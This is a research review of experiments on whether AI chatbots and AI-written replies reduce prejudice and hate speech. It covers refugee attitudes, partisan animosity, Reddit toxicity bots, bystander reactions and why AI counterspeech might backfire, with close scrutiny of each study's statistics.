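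Rabb and colleagues conclude that correcting false beliefs can reduce prejudice without appealing to empathy. Experiments on attitudes to refugees seem to suggest otherwise. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of conversation with gpt-oss 20b, a small OpenAI model. The first experiment had 554 participants in the United Kingdom. A control group chatted with the model about cats and dogs, and another group read a flyer of facts about refugees.

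| Conversation | What the model did | Support for refugees | Support for refugee policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking | Corrected misconceptions with data | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Interview | Asked people to examine their own values and reasons | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| Empathy | Drew attention to refugees' fear, loss and uncertainty | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| Roleplay | Put the participant in a refugee's place, for example at a border crossing | +9.7 | +5.7 |

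The figures are percentage-point changes compared with the control group. Both roleplay results were clearly statistically significant, but neither debunking result was. "Support" means compassion, a sense of moral obligation and willingness to help. None of the conversations changed people's general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy refugees seemed.

These results conflict less with the study of antisemitic theories than they first appear to. Rabb and colleagues chose people who held a particular false belief and had the model argue against it. Bashardoust and colleagues recruited members of the public who leaned slightly left on average, and many of them may have had no serious misconception to correct. Debunking didn't improve attitudes to Jews across Rabb and colleagues' whole sample either. It improved them only among people who started out unfavourable, and the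 refugee experiments did not examine the equivalent group separately.

Roleplay had some advantages besides its content. It lasted twelve rounds, compared with six for the other three persuasive conversations, and its purpose was obvious. The flyer also revealed what the study was about, but roleplay raised support for refugees by 7.5 points more, so demand effects (participants giving the answers they think researchers want) probably don't explain the whole result. The interview and empathy conversations did not clearly do better than the flyer.

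A second experiment, with 250 people in Kenya, again found the largest rise in support after roleplay (12.6 points), although debunking also raised support (6.9 points). The third experiment was again in the United Kingdom and included a follow-up after two weeks. At that point, roleplay's estimated effects were 5.9 points on support (p = 0.118) and 9.6 points on policies (p = 0.070). Neither was significant, even with the more lenient one-sided tests. But the estimates had not fallen close to zero, so it remains unclear whether the effect lasts.

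All the outcomes were self-reports. Nobody donated, volunteered or posted anything as part of the measurements.

### From attitudes to actions

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) did include a small test of behaviour. In the experiment, published in August, 658 white US adults with no Latin American background had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. The model described Latin American immigrants to one group as fellow members of a single American "we" (a common identity), and to another as both Latin American and American (a dual identity). A third group heard about differences and possible conflicts, and a control group discussed technology.

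The researchers then measured recategorisation, a change in whether people see others as "us" or "them". Participants who heard about a common or dual identity were about 0.3 standard deviations less inclined than the control group to see immigrants as a separate group. Their willingness to help hardly changed. The common-identity group said they were somewhat more likely to take actions such as petitioning on immigrants' behalf (p = 0.032), but the dual-identity group did not, and neither group was more willing to give money or goods.

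For the behavioural test, participants could leave an email address to get updates from each of three organisations that help immigrants. The control group signed up for an average of 0.27 organisations, the common-identity group for 0.30 and the dual-identity group for 0.31. These differences are far from statistically significant, but so few people signed up that the test could have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the difference between the common-identity and control groups runs from 0.13 fewer sign-ups to 0.20 more. Across all participants, stated willingness to act explained only about 8% of the variation in sign-ups, which is a weak link even given the usual gap between what people intend and what they do.

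The effects on recategorisation are themselves uncertain, because of a problem that also affected the Polish experiment on X. Jeboda and colleagues removed participants who could not correctly say what the chatbot had talked about. This excluded 35% of the common-identity group and 25% of the dual-identity group, but only 2% of the control group. People who noticed and remembered the message may already have been more open to it. If so, the exclusions would have made the conversations look more effective than they were, and the lack of any visible effect on sign-ups would be stronger evidence that the conversations did not increase them.

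*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, July 2026) reports five experiments, with a total of 3,960 US Democrats and Republicans, in which participants talked to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the opposing party. In the experiment that measured behaviour, 1,069 people spent five minutes either asking such a chatbot about immigration or, in the control group, debating cats and dogs with another chatbot. They then had to choose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes reflecting on their own death. Of those who had talked to the simulated opponent, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of the control group (p = 0.025), a difference of about one person in 17.

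Most participants were therefore willing to talk to the other side without help from a chatbot, and they made their choice minutes after the chat ended. In a separate experiment, Democrats rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly (out of 100) right after talking to a simulated Republican. A week later, the estimated difference was 1.03 points and not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the change in behaviour lasted longer than the warmth.

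Jeboda and colleagues suggest that the arguments that change people's attitudes may not be the ones that prompt them to act. They draw on *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which conversations about a petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. People who learned more from the conversation changed their attitudes more but were not more likely to sign.

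Models can evidently change behaviour when the conversation is about one specific act that takes a few seconds. Reducing hate speech is harder because the person has to hold back repeatedly, over weeks, among the same friends and followers. The closest laboratory measure to posting comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which participants wrote mock social media posts after a model had argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Debunking greatly improved the posts, but nobody published them. In the same experiments, models could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it.

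### The average effect and its spread

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

This figure compares AI with human persuaders, so an average near zero means that the two were about equally persuasive, not that AI had no effect. It therefore does not conflict with the large effects in the debunking studies, which compared a persuasive conversation with an irrelevant one.

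The 12 estimates behind the average also varied widely, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. When Hölbling and colleagues tested whether format alone explained the differences, conversations were not significantly more persuasive than single messages. In a statistical model that also accounted for the topic and the AI system, single messages did much worse, by 0.49 standard deviations. But that model used five predictors to explain 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data. The meta-analysis therefore can't settle whether conversations work because of the back-and-forth, which is the most important question for single public replies.

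The participants all came from online survey panels, and only one of the 12 estimates concerned behaviour, in a quiz. The search also ended in May 2025, and newer models are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did better than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at changing attitudes and at getting people to donate real money. If AI-written counterspeech fails, it is increasingly unlikely to be because models lack persuasive skill in general.

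### People who did not ask to talk

The largest obstacle to applying these results is that everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part. Costello and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge. Matt Williams, who leads antisemitism research at the ADL, said in its press release that the next step is working out how to get people to use such tools.

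An AI may at least be easier to face than a person. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how long people would contemplate their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation with a political opponent. On average, people would accept 9.7 minutes to avoid a human opponent and 5.1 minutes to avoid an AI one. They clearly preferred the AI, but they still disliked the prospect, even though they had no reason to feel under attack. Someone who posts hate speech and is unexpectedly rebuked in front of his followers has more to lose by giving way than someone answering a survey in private.

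The participants also need not have sent any hate speech themselves. In the study of antisemitic theories, anyone who rated a statement above 50 counted as a believer, and half of an ordinary survey sample qualified. Probably far fewer people attack Jews online. Those who do may post for approval, amusement or provocation as well as from conviction, so correcting a belief may remove only one of their reasons.

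Appeals to empathy may work differently in different settings. Maarouf and Feuerriegel, two of the three researchers behind the experiment with Llama 3 on X, also worked on the refugee experiments. An AI's appeal to empathy raised support for refugees by 3.6 points in a private, six-round conversation. AI-written appeals to empathy in two or three public sentences on X appeared to make senders slightly less likely to delete their posts. The targets, models and outcomes also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that an approach that works in one setting will work in the other.

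The conversation studies provide good evidence that some people with prejudiced beliefs will reconsider them if they sit through a detailed answer to their own reasons, but very little evidence that a one-off public reply could have the same effect. They better support using a reply to invite the people who posted the hate speech to a private conversation, provided they accept. Researchers would still need to track what those people posted afterwards, as *Taming Toxic Talk* did with Reddit users.

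## Do private conversations change what toxic users post afterwards?

In the closest test so far, private conversations with a chatbot made no measurable difference to what people posted over the next four weeks. For *Taming Toxic Talk*, Jeremy Foote, Deepak Kumar and colleagues invited Reddit users to talk to a bot shortly after moderators removed one of their comments, and 893 people agreed. Unlike participants in the belief-change experiments, they were not paid. The researchers tracked their comments instead of asking for their opinions.

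The trial covered toxic comments in general, not just hate speech. A comment qualified if it had been removed and scored at least 0.7 on Perspective API, or at least 0.85 if software rather than a person had removed it. Most of the ten randomly chosen examples in the appendix are ordinary swearing and insults, which is typical of toxic comments on Reddit. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, estimated that 63% of them are insults and 14% attack someone's identity. The trial's result may therefore not apply to people who post hate speech out of conviction.

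### An invitation from the moderators

Foote and colleagues approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven subreddits took part, including r/aww, r/futurology and r/india. The bot sent its invitations through modmail, the channel moderators use to contact users. In *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, a paper about the software, the same team recommends modmail because people are more likely to see the message and less likely to report it as spam. The invitation identified the sender as a bot built by researchers.

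Only people who replied "yes" entered the trial. The software then randomly assigned them to a bot or to a control group that received no further messages, so both groups contained only people willing to talk.

People in the control group had also just had a comment removed and had read the invitation, which in the first wave told them that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic. The trial therefore measures what a conversation adds to the removal and the invitation. If the invitation alone made people more careful, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not show it.

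In the first wave, from August to December 2023, the bot opened by quoting the removed comment and asking why the person had written it. Foote and colleagues tested three styles:

- a default bot that explained why the comment was inappropriate
- a bot that told stories about the dangers of toxic comments
- a bot that appealed to the community's norms and rules

Many participants became defensive or found the bots condescending. For the second wave, which ran until April 2024, the researchers instructed the bots to be casual and avoid judging, and stopped including the removed comment in the invitation. One of the two new bots opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

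The bots used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The median conversation had three messages from each side, about the same as in the debunking experiments, and lasted 21 minutes.

### Better conversations with fewer people

The researchers labelled each conversation as reflective, hostile, both or neither, leaving out people who never answered the opening question. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation of how many such conversations each approach would produce if everyone who agreed got a bot.

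| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed to take part | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| Assigned to a bot | 305 | 248 |
| Answered the opening question | 272 | 185 |
| Reflective, among those who answered | 12% | 34% |
| Hostile, among those who answered | 29% | 11% |
| Reflective conversations per 100 people invited | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Hostile conversations per 100 people invited | 5.1 | 0.8 |

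The gentler approach nearly tripled the rate of reflection among people who talked to the bot, but hardly changed it among everyone invited. It mostly avoided hostile conversations, perhaps because the new invitation attracted fewer people who wanted to argue about their removed comment. The researchers didn't assign people to the waves at random, and they changed the invitation, opening question and bots' instructions together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better bots.

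"Reflective" was also a broad label. Some of these people promised to do better or asked for advice. Others understood their behaviour and were content with it, like the participant who admitted that they "enjoy being able to vent out vitriol" from behind a keyboard.

### The next four weeks

Foote and colleagues measured average toxicity, the share of comments with a toxicity score above 0.5, the number of comments, and whether moderators removed another of the user's comments. In the second wave, they also recorded whether Reddit suspended the account. These outcomes give 27 comparisons between a bot and its control group. None was statistically significant, although about one would be expected by chance. The smallest p-value was 0.075, for a rise in commenting in the community after people talked to the storytelling bot.

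The researchers also combined the bots' results within each wave, which gives more precise estimates. They report toxicity in units of two standard deviations, so the table doubles their figures to convert them to standard deviations (SD). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of being assigned to a bot | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
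| Average toxicity | −0.09 SD (−0.32 to +0.15) | +0.05 SD (−0.13 to +0.22) |
| Share of comments that were toxic | −0.04 SD (−0.28 to +0.19) | +0.03 SD (−0.15 to +0.20) |
| Had another comment removed | −2.4 points (−13.2 to +8.4) | +0.2 points (−8.0 to +8.5) |
| Suspended by Reddit | Not measured | −0.8 points (−6.3 to +4.6) |

These intervals rule out a large fall in toxicity. The conversations about antisemitic conspiracy theories lowered belief by 0.64 standard deviations. An effect on toxicity half that size would fall just outside the first wave's interval and far outside the second's. By a rough calculation from the appendix, one standard deviation of toxicity is about 0.1 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, so the second wave's interval runs from a fall of about 0.013 in a person's average score to a rise of about 0.022.

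Small effects remain possible in both directions. Gennaro and colleagues estimated that perspective messages reduced later xenophobic posting by 0.084 standard deviations, and a similar effect on toxicity would be consistent with the results of both waves. About 60% of the second wave's control group had another comment removed within four weeks. The interval is consistent with a fall to 52% or a rise to 68 or 69%, so the trial can't exclude a moderate benefit or a modest backfire.

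The suspension data don't show whether the conversations made suspension more or less likely. Roughly one in ten people in the control group had their account suspended, and the conversations could have cut that rate by more than half or raised it by nearly half.

The trial also can't show that all five styles are equally ineffective, because each bot talked to only about 100 to 135 people. For the storytelling bot, the interval for average toxicity includes improvements as large as 0.41 standard deviations.

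### Why reflection didn't become measurable change

Participants may have promised to behave better to look good to the researchers, who they knew had built the bot, or to end an awkward conversation. Foote and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it because they didn't survey people's attitudes separately. It can't explain everyone's answers, since many participants insulted the bot or defended what they had written.

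Others may have meant what they said but not acted on it. Across the 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), treatments that strengthened people's intentions changed their behaviour by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. An effect of that size across everyone assigned to a bot would lie outside both waves' intervals for average toxicity. But only about a quarter of those assigned to a bot in the second wave had a reflective conversation. If they alone improved by 0.36, the group's average would improve by only 0.09, which the trial could easily have missed.

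The participants' promises were also vague. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, distinguish an intention to reach a goal, such as getting fit, from an intention to do something specific, such as exercising five times a week. One participant's promise to "spread less toxicity online" is a goal. To keep it, the participant has to notice in the middle of an argument that the promise applies, and then do something else.

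More specific plans might help. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, bots instructed to use implementation intentions (planning when and how to act) raised petition signing by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for bots that focused on information about the issue. Signing a petition takes only a minute, so this is weak evidence about what toxic users would post afterwards. Foote and colleagues suggest that future bots could ask for commitments and send follow-up messages.

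The paper's follow-up analyses focused on a different explanation, that the conversations went best with people who had little room to become less toxic. People whose earlier comments were more toxic did have more hostile conversations (p < 0.001). The paper reports that the probability of hostility was 0.801 higher for someone one standard deviation above average toxicity than for someone one standard deviation below. That can't be right, because the unscaled coefficient in the appendix implies a rise of only 0.321 from the lowest possible toxicity score to the highest. The 0.801 comes from a rescaled version of the coefficient, and the difference between the two people is about 7 or 8 percentage points. Earlier behaviour, activity and subreddit together explained less than 5% of the variation in hostility.

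The other half of the explanation has less support. People who reflected had been less toxic beforehand than the other participants who answered, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.123).

Many individuals may still have had little room to improve. Kumar and colleagues found that a typical Reddit account that posts toxic comments posted six in 18 months, or about one every three months. At that rate, most such people would post none in the following four weeks whether or not they talked to a bot. But that study defined toxicity much more strictly than the trial's outcome measure, which would have counted many more comments.

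The removals are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In the control groups, moderators removed another comment within four weeks from about 70% of people in the first wave and 60% in the second. Moderators also remove comments for reasons other than toxicity, but these people were clearly still breaking rules. In the second wave, the reflective participants were about as likely as other people who answered the bot to have another comment removed. In the first, they were an estimated 13 percentage points more likely, but the difference was not statistically significant.

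Foote and colleagues also checked whether some people had become less toxic while others became more toxic, so that the changes cancelled out. They conclude that this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because neither reflection nor hostility predicted how a person's toxicity changed. This evidence is weak because the groups were small. For reflective people in the second wave, the interval runs from 0.32 standard deviations better than the others to 0.44 worse. The researchers also couldn't assign anyone to reflect, so these comparisons weren't randomised.

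Of the four explanations, the follow-up analyses support only the link between earlier toxicity and hostile conversations, and that link is modest. The evidence for a lack of room for improvement is partial at best, and the trial didn't test the other two explanations.

### The people who ignored the invitation

Even if this trial had found a clear benefit, it would have applied only to people willing to talk, and 88% of those invited across both waves did not take part. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who agreed, but it can't show how the rest would have reacted. The communities were also self-selected, since the moderators of most of the subreddits approached did not join.

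A platform's overall benefit depends on how much of the toxicity comes from people who accept:

fall in toxic comments = participants' share of toxic comments × fall among participants

Suppose a better bot cut participants' toxic comments by 20%. If the 12% of invited users who accepted wrote 12% of the group's toxic comments, the group's total would fall by 2.4%. If they each wrote half as many as the people who refused, their share would be about 6.4% and the total would fall by 1.3%. Reporting that "the bot reduces toxicity by 20%" would therefore be very misleading about the platform unless the report said that the figure applies only to participants.

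Occasional offenders can still account for most toxic comments. Of the toxic accounts they could classify, Kumar and colleagues labelled 71% as occasional offenders. Toxic comments typically made up 2.4% of what these people posted, but they commented so much that they wrote about 70% of all the toxic comments. The worst offenders, with 18% toxic comments, wrote 3%. A bot that reached only occasional offenders could therefore reduce the total considerably if enough of them agreed to talk and changed their behaviour, though it would do little for someone whom one persistent abuser follows from thread to thread.

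Researchers could learn more about the people who refuse to take part by comparing their earlier public comments with those of participants. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* includes code for this and a warning about collecting data on people who haven't consented. The comparison would show whether the two groups had behaved differently in the past, but not whether a conversation would have worked on the people who declined it.

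Foote and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise participation by lifting bans or suspensions for people who engage with a bot in good faith. More of the persistent offenders might then take part, but they would also have a strong reason to fake remorse, so how well the conversation went would predict their later posts even less reliably.

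## What do replies do to bystanders and to the wider discussion?

A public reply is visible to everyone who reads the thread, so it could do some good even if the person who posted the hate speech ignores it. Private conversations can only affect people who agree to have them. Most counterspeakers write for bystanders, and the Dangerous Speech Project (2021) describes a group that planned its replies around Facebook's algorithms. The evidence that writing for bystanders works is mixed, and very little of it concerns AI-written replies on a live platform.

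### How a reply could work through its audience

The argument depends on social norms, people's sense of what others commonly do and approve of. In the doctoral dissertation *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*, Cypris (2024) explains that people learn an online forum's norms from what others have posted there. If nobody answers the Mill Road post, a neighbour may conclude that most readers agree with it or don't mind it. A reply shows that somebody objects and may also make the post seem more harmful. People are more likely to step in when they think something serious is happening.

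After seeing a reply, a neighbour who disagreed with the post but thought she was alone might comment too. Another might decide not to add a joke about immigrants. The sender, who may have posted partly for approval, would get fewer likes and less encouragement to post again.

One stranger's reply is weak evidence of what a community thinks, and a bot's reply is weaker still if readers know a bot wrote it. Replying can also do harm. A platform's algorithms may treat new comments as a sign of interest and show the hateful post to more people. Bystanders may feel that someone else has dealt with the problem. Large numbers of replies, which an AI system could produce in minutes, can look like bullying. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* reports that the counterspeech network #iamhere faced this accusation after its members overwhelmed a conversation.

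### Do people speak up after someone else objects?

In one experiment by Cypris, participants visited a mock social media forum repeatedly over two weeks and read hateful comments that appeared to come from other users. Some also saw counterspeech, while others saw only neutral replies. From this and experiments in other settings, Cypris concludes that counterspeech encourages bystanders to object and changes how normal objecting seems and how severe the hate speech seems. Repeated visits make a mock forum more realistic than a single survey question, but participants still had no friends or followers watching them.

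Earlier studies disagree on whether replies encourage bystanders to speak out. Cypris reports that after Miškolci and colleagues (2018) replied to anti-Roma comments on Facebook, other users posted more comments in support of Roma people. The senders of the anti-Roma comments were twenty times more likely to continue posting hate speech than to admit they had done wrong. The replies may therefore have influenced bystanders even though they failed to change the senders' behaviour. But Cypris points out that the replies may simply have made the threads more visible, so that more people who would have objected anyway saw them. In a controlled experiment by Leonhard and colleagues (2018), where visibility could not change, counterspeech did not make people more willing to speak out.

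Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling Hate Speech Online*, also found no overall effect. They showed 246 adults in the UK a mock Twitter thread containing a racist comment about Chinese people. Four groups also saw a reply, which either tried to educate the sender, called on others to step in, changed the subject or insulted the sender, while a control group saw no reply. Participants then rated how likely they were to do eight things, such as reporting the comment, comforting the target or sharing the hateful tweet. The only clear effect was that people who saw someone change the subject were more inclined to ignore the hate speech.

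With about 49 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.57 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants may also have made their intentions sound better than they were. They rated their intentions twice, the second time after a reminder that their answers were confidential. In the second ratings, they said they were more likely to try to educate the sender and less likely to express a similar view. A promise of confidentiality should make it easier to admit to unflattering intentions, but these answers became more flattering, a change that Jia and Schumann take as a sign that the reminder worked.

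In Buerger's research on #jagärhär, the Swedish branch of the counterspeech group #iamhere, members said they felt braver and more capable when they replied together, according to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Research Review*. They had chosen to join, however, so their experience may not apply to someone who happens to scroll past a reply.

Evidence on how bystanders behave on live platforms is mostly limited to likes and comment counts. Gennaro and colleagues found fewer likes for hateful tweets that received a reply. The Polish experiment with GPT-4 found more comments but didn't record which side they took.

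### Civilbot and the silent opponents of hate

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how bystanders react to a bot. The researchers used GPT-5 to write replies to 27 hateful posts from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and displayed them on an imitation of the site. The replies came from "Civilbot", which was labelled as an official agent of the platform.

The researchers combined three choices to make eight strategies:

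- a question or a statement
- a friendly tone or a sharp one
- an appeal to reason, such as a fact or a contradiction, or an appeal to emotion, such as condemning the sender or supporting the target

The study had a within-subject design, in which each participant saw all eight strategies, each under a different post. This lets researchers compare the same person's reactions to different replies, so it matters less that some people rate everything highly. In each of the eight sessions, participants read a hateful post and answered questions, then read Civilbot's reply and answered more questions. They could also like the reply or write a comment. Interviews followed. The analysis covered 52 people aged 18 to 27, recruited through the messaging app WeChat.

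On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated Civilbot 3.33 on average for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. They rated appeals to reason higher than appeals to emotion, especially when the tone was friendly. Some found "I stand with" messages hollow because they came from a machine.

Participants' confidence in answering hate speech and their willingness to take part rose only modestly after they read the replies, and the strategy used made no significant difference to either. Wang and colleagues write that a positive tone increased both, but their test of tone was not significant (p = 0.198). Their effect sizes also imply that the analysis treated the 416 sessions as coming from 416 different people, which loses the main advantage of a within-subject design and can hide real differences.

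It is also unclear whether the replies caused the modest rise, because participants got a reply in every session and there was no control condition. People who have just read something hateful might become more willing to answer it after a minute's thought, whatever they read next.

The interviews explain why the average change might be small. Participants described four reactions, which pull in opposite directions:

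| | More inclined to join in | Less inclined to join in |
|---|---|---|
| Civilbot's reply seemed good | It gave them arguments or examples to build on | It had already said what needed saying |
| Civilbot's reply seemed poor | They wanted to correct or improve it | They doubted they could do better than an AI |

A better-written reply could therefore encourage some bystanders and make others feel they aren't needed. The interviews can't show which reaction would be more common on a real platform. Bystanders who leave the writing to a bot can still help. One participant said, "I don't want to be the pioneer or opinion leader", but was happy to like a reply and hoped that thousands of others would too. Those likes would show the sender and the targets that people objected.

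Participants' own comments tended to be harsher than they wanted Civilbot's to be, so if a bot got more people to join in, the thread could contain both more opposition to hate and more hostility. Participants also suggested that the bot avoid drawing unwanted attention to hateful posts by answering only those that many people had already seen.

The researchers chose people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. That sample suits a study of whether silent opponents might speak up, but it can't show whether a reply would persuade an undecided reader. The main measures recorded what participants said they were inclined to do rather than what they did. The experiment on confronting a slur showed that people can greatly overestimate how often they would object. A researcher was also present during the sessions, and one participant said the lack of privacy had kept them from commenting.

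### Plain opinions in German Twitter discussions

Observational studies avoid the artificial setting by examining replies that ordinary users chose to write. *Collective moderation* covers about 1.15 million tweets from 2015 to 2018, in 130,127 discussions that began with posts by German news organisations, journalists, bloggers or politicians. Software labelled the tweets by style, emotional tone and whether they mentioned the writer's own group or another group. The researchers then looked at what followed in a person's next tweet after someone replied to them, over the course of 3,569 longer discussions, and across the whole collection from day to day.

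Opinions expressed without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity on all three scales, even when they contained no facts. An example under the Mill Road post would be "I've lived here for years and I don't see it that way." The associations were small and mostly limited to the next tweet or the same day. Sarcasm was also followed by less hate within discussions.

Constructive comments, such as facts and honest questions, were followed by less toxicity but also by more language resembling that of organised political groups at the extremes. Civilbot's audience preferred facts and reasoning, so the replies that bystanders rate highly may not be the ones that calm a discussion. Mentions of social groups tended to precede more hate, even when the writer was being inclusive. The collection contained too few appeals to empathy for the researchers to judge whether this also applies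 to replies that describe the feelings of the people under attack.

If plain opinions do reduce hate, the case for elaborate AI-written rebuttals is weaker, because a volunteer can write a one-line objection in seconds. But the software labelled the style of a tweet, not whether it opposed hate speech, so some of the "opinions" may have supported the person they answered or been about something else. The analysis of individual replies also left out people who didn't tweet again in the same discussion after getting a reply.

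For the two larger scales, the researchers used a time-series model that predicts hate from its earlier levels and from the styles of current and recent tweets. They acknowledge that this model can't establish causes. The day-to-day result may also be partly an effect of averaging. Opinions without insults are unlikely to be hateful, so a day with more of them will have a lower average level of hate even if they influenced nobody.

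In the same data, hate and toxicity fell briefly after activists founded the counterspeech group Reconquista Internet in April 2018. But mass protests also took place across Germany that summer, and the data can't separate their effects from the group's.

### Newcomers to hateful forums

In a forum devoted to hatred, most of the audience may side with the person posting hate speech. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful subreddits contained hate speech, to see whether the first reply affected whether these people stayed.

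The researchers used matching, which tries to imitate an experiment by comparing people who were alike before they got a reply. They formed 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers, in which one got counterspeech, one got a different kind of reply and one got no reply. A statistical model estimated each person's chances of getting each kind of reply (the propensity score), and they grouped people with similar chances. The model used 13 characteristics, including the meaning and tone of the comment, its score from other users, how busy the thread was and how active the person had been on Reddit.

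Newcomers counted as staying if they later posted in another thread in the same subreddit, so that an angry argument with the counterspeaker wouldn't be mistaken for commitment to the group.

Newcomers who got counterspeech were an estimated 2.0 percentage points less likely to stay (p = 0.001), while those who got a hateful reply were 3.1 points more likely to stay (p = 0.001). People whose first comment scored well with other users were also more likely to return. These results fit the idea that approval keeps people posting and that objections can weaken this effect.

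However, people who leave a subreddit may not have given up hate speech. Hickey and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people had changed their minds, kept reading in silence or moved to a more welcoming forum. The researchers also checked 100 replies that their software had labelled as counterspeech and found that 81 were.

The replies may also have made the threads more hostile. Counterspeech was on average 88% more toxic than replies that contained neither counterspeech nor hate speech, and the more toxic a reply was, the more often it drew a toxic answer. Even mild counterspeech drew toxic answers more often than other mild replies did. A newcomer might therefore leave the group after an exchange that made the discussion worse for everyone else. Toxicity didn't appear to make counterspeech better at driving newcomers away, since the estimated fall was still 2.0 points when the researchers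 analysed only non-toxic counterspeech.

### Why matching can't replace random assignment

Matching can only account for differences that researchers have recorded. People who write counterspeech may choose where to reply based on things that the data don't contain. In the focus groups run by Dinkar and colleagues, experienced counterspeakers considered much more than the text of a post before deciding whether to answer.

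Suppose 1,000 threads like the one about Mill Road look the same in a researcher's data, but half are already calming down and half are heating up. Senders post more hate in 10% of the calming threads and 30% of those heating up, whether or not anyone replies. Volunteers prefer threads where they think someone might listen, so they answer 300 of the calming threads and 100 of the others.

| | Calming threads | Threads heating up | Senders who post more hate |
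|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replied | 300 | 100 | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Nobody replied | 200 | 400 | 140 of 600 (23%) |

The replies appear to have cut further hate by eight percentage points, but they had no effect. The apparent drop is due to confounding, because the state of the thread affected both whether someone replied and what the sender did next. If the data showed which threads were calming down, the researcher could compare calming threads that got a reply with calming threads that didn't, and would correctly find no effect. Without that information, a researcher who uses matching would treat all 1,000 threads as alike.

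If a computer had instead chosen 500 of the threads at random to get a reply, about half the threads in each group would have been calming down, and the rate of further hate would have been about 20% in both.

Much less confounding could produce a difference as small as the one among newcomers. In this example, replies would appear to cut further hate by two points if 55% of the answered threads were calming down, compared with 45% of the unanswered ones. Hickey and colleagues matched people on the wording of their comments and the activity in their threads, which should remove some of this bias. But if counterspeakers tended to answer newcomers who seemed half-hearted in ways the software missed, those newcomers might have left anyway. If counterspeakers instead preferred the fiercest arguments, a useful reply could look useless or harmful.

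### What targets get from a reply

There is very little evidence on how replies affect the people whom hate speech attacks. The theoretical case for replying is strong. *Too civil to care?* says that targets tend to interpret bystanders' silence as agreement with the hate speech. A visible objection should therefore reassure them. Cypris calls research on targets encouraging and cites work suggesting that they feel supported and reassured when others speak up for them.

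Recent experiments are less encouraging. In *You Got My Back?*, Van Houtven, Acquah and Obermaier (2024) showed homophobic or racist hate speech to members of the minorities it attacked, with 225 participants in the first experiment and 194 in the second. More severe hate speech made participants feel a greater threat to their identity. Those who felt more threatened tended to have more hostile attitudes towards the majority group, a stronger wish to avoid its members, or both. Counterspeech did little to prevent any of this. It reduced the sense of threat only in the experiment on racism, when the reply came from a member of the majority and the hate speech was less severe.

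These experiments measured feelings and intentions, not whether targets kept posting or left the platform. That gap matters because hate speech can drive its targets out of a discussion. The effect of the one helpful kind of reply also depended on who wrote it. If targets are reassured because a member of the majority took their side, an openly AI-written reply may not have the same effect.

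## Why might a reply from an AI fail or make things worse?

People who study or write counterspeech have offered at least six reasons why an AI's reply might fail or make things worse: readers recognise machine-written text and resent it, a bot has no standing to enforce a norm, the tone is preachy, people resist when pressured, the reply rewards those who want a reaction, or one message is not enough. No live trial of AI-written replies has tested any of these explanations.

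The best-known explanation is the one *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* offers for its own results, that people recognised the replies as AI-written. It argues that people spot tailored AI text more easily than generic text, and that senders who realised a machine had written to them may have felt deceived or refused to change. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask any senders what they thought of the replies. Yet *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), a report by 20 researchers and practitioners, presents it as a finding, stating that in this experiment replies that seemed inauthentic or left users feeling deceived provoked a backlash.

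The apparent backfire may be due to chance, since none of the experiment's 18 main comparisons is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If so, a larger trial of the same replies would find that they did no worse than not replying. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of research on counterspeech in general, reports that some studies found it encouraged more hate, so backfires aren't specific to AI. But the AI-written replies on X also had no detectable benefit, which needs explaining even if they did no harm.

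### What the live trials varied

An AI-written reply can reach a reader in three ways:

- from a disclosed bot, whose profile or message says that software wrote the text
- from an undisclosed account, which researchers run but which looks like an ordinary user's
- from a person who drafted it with AI and posts it under their own name

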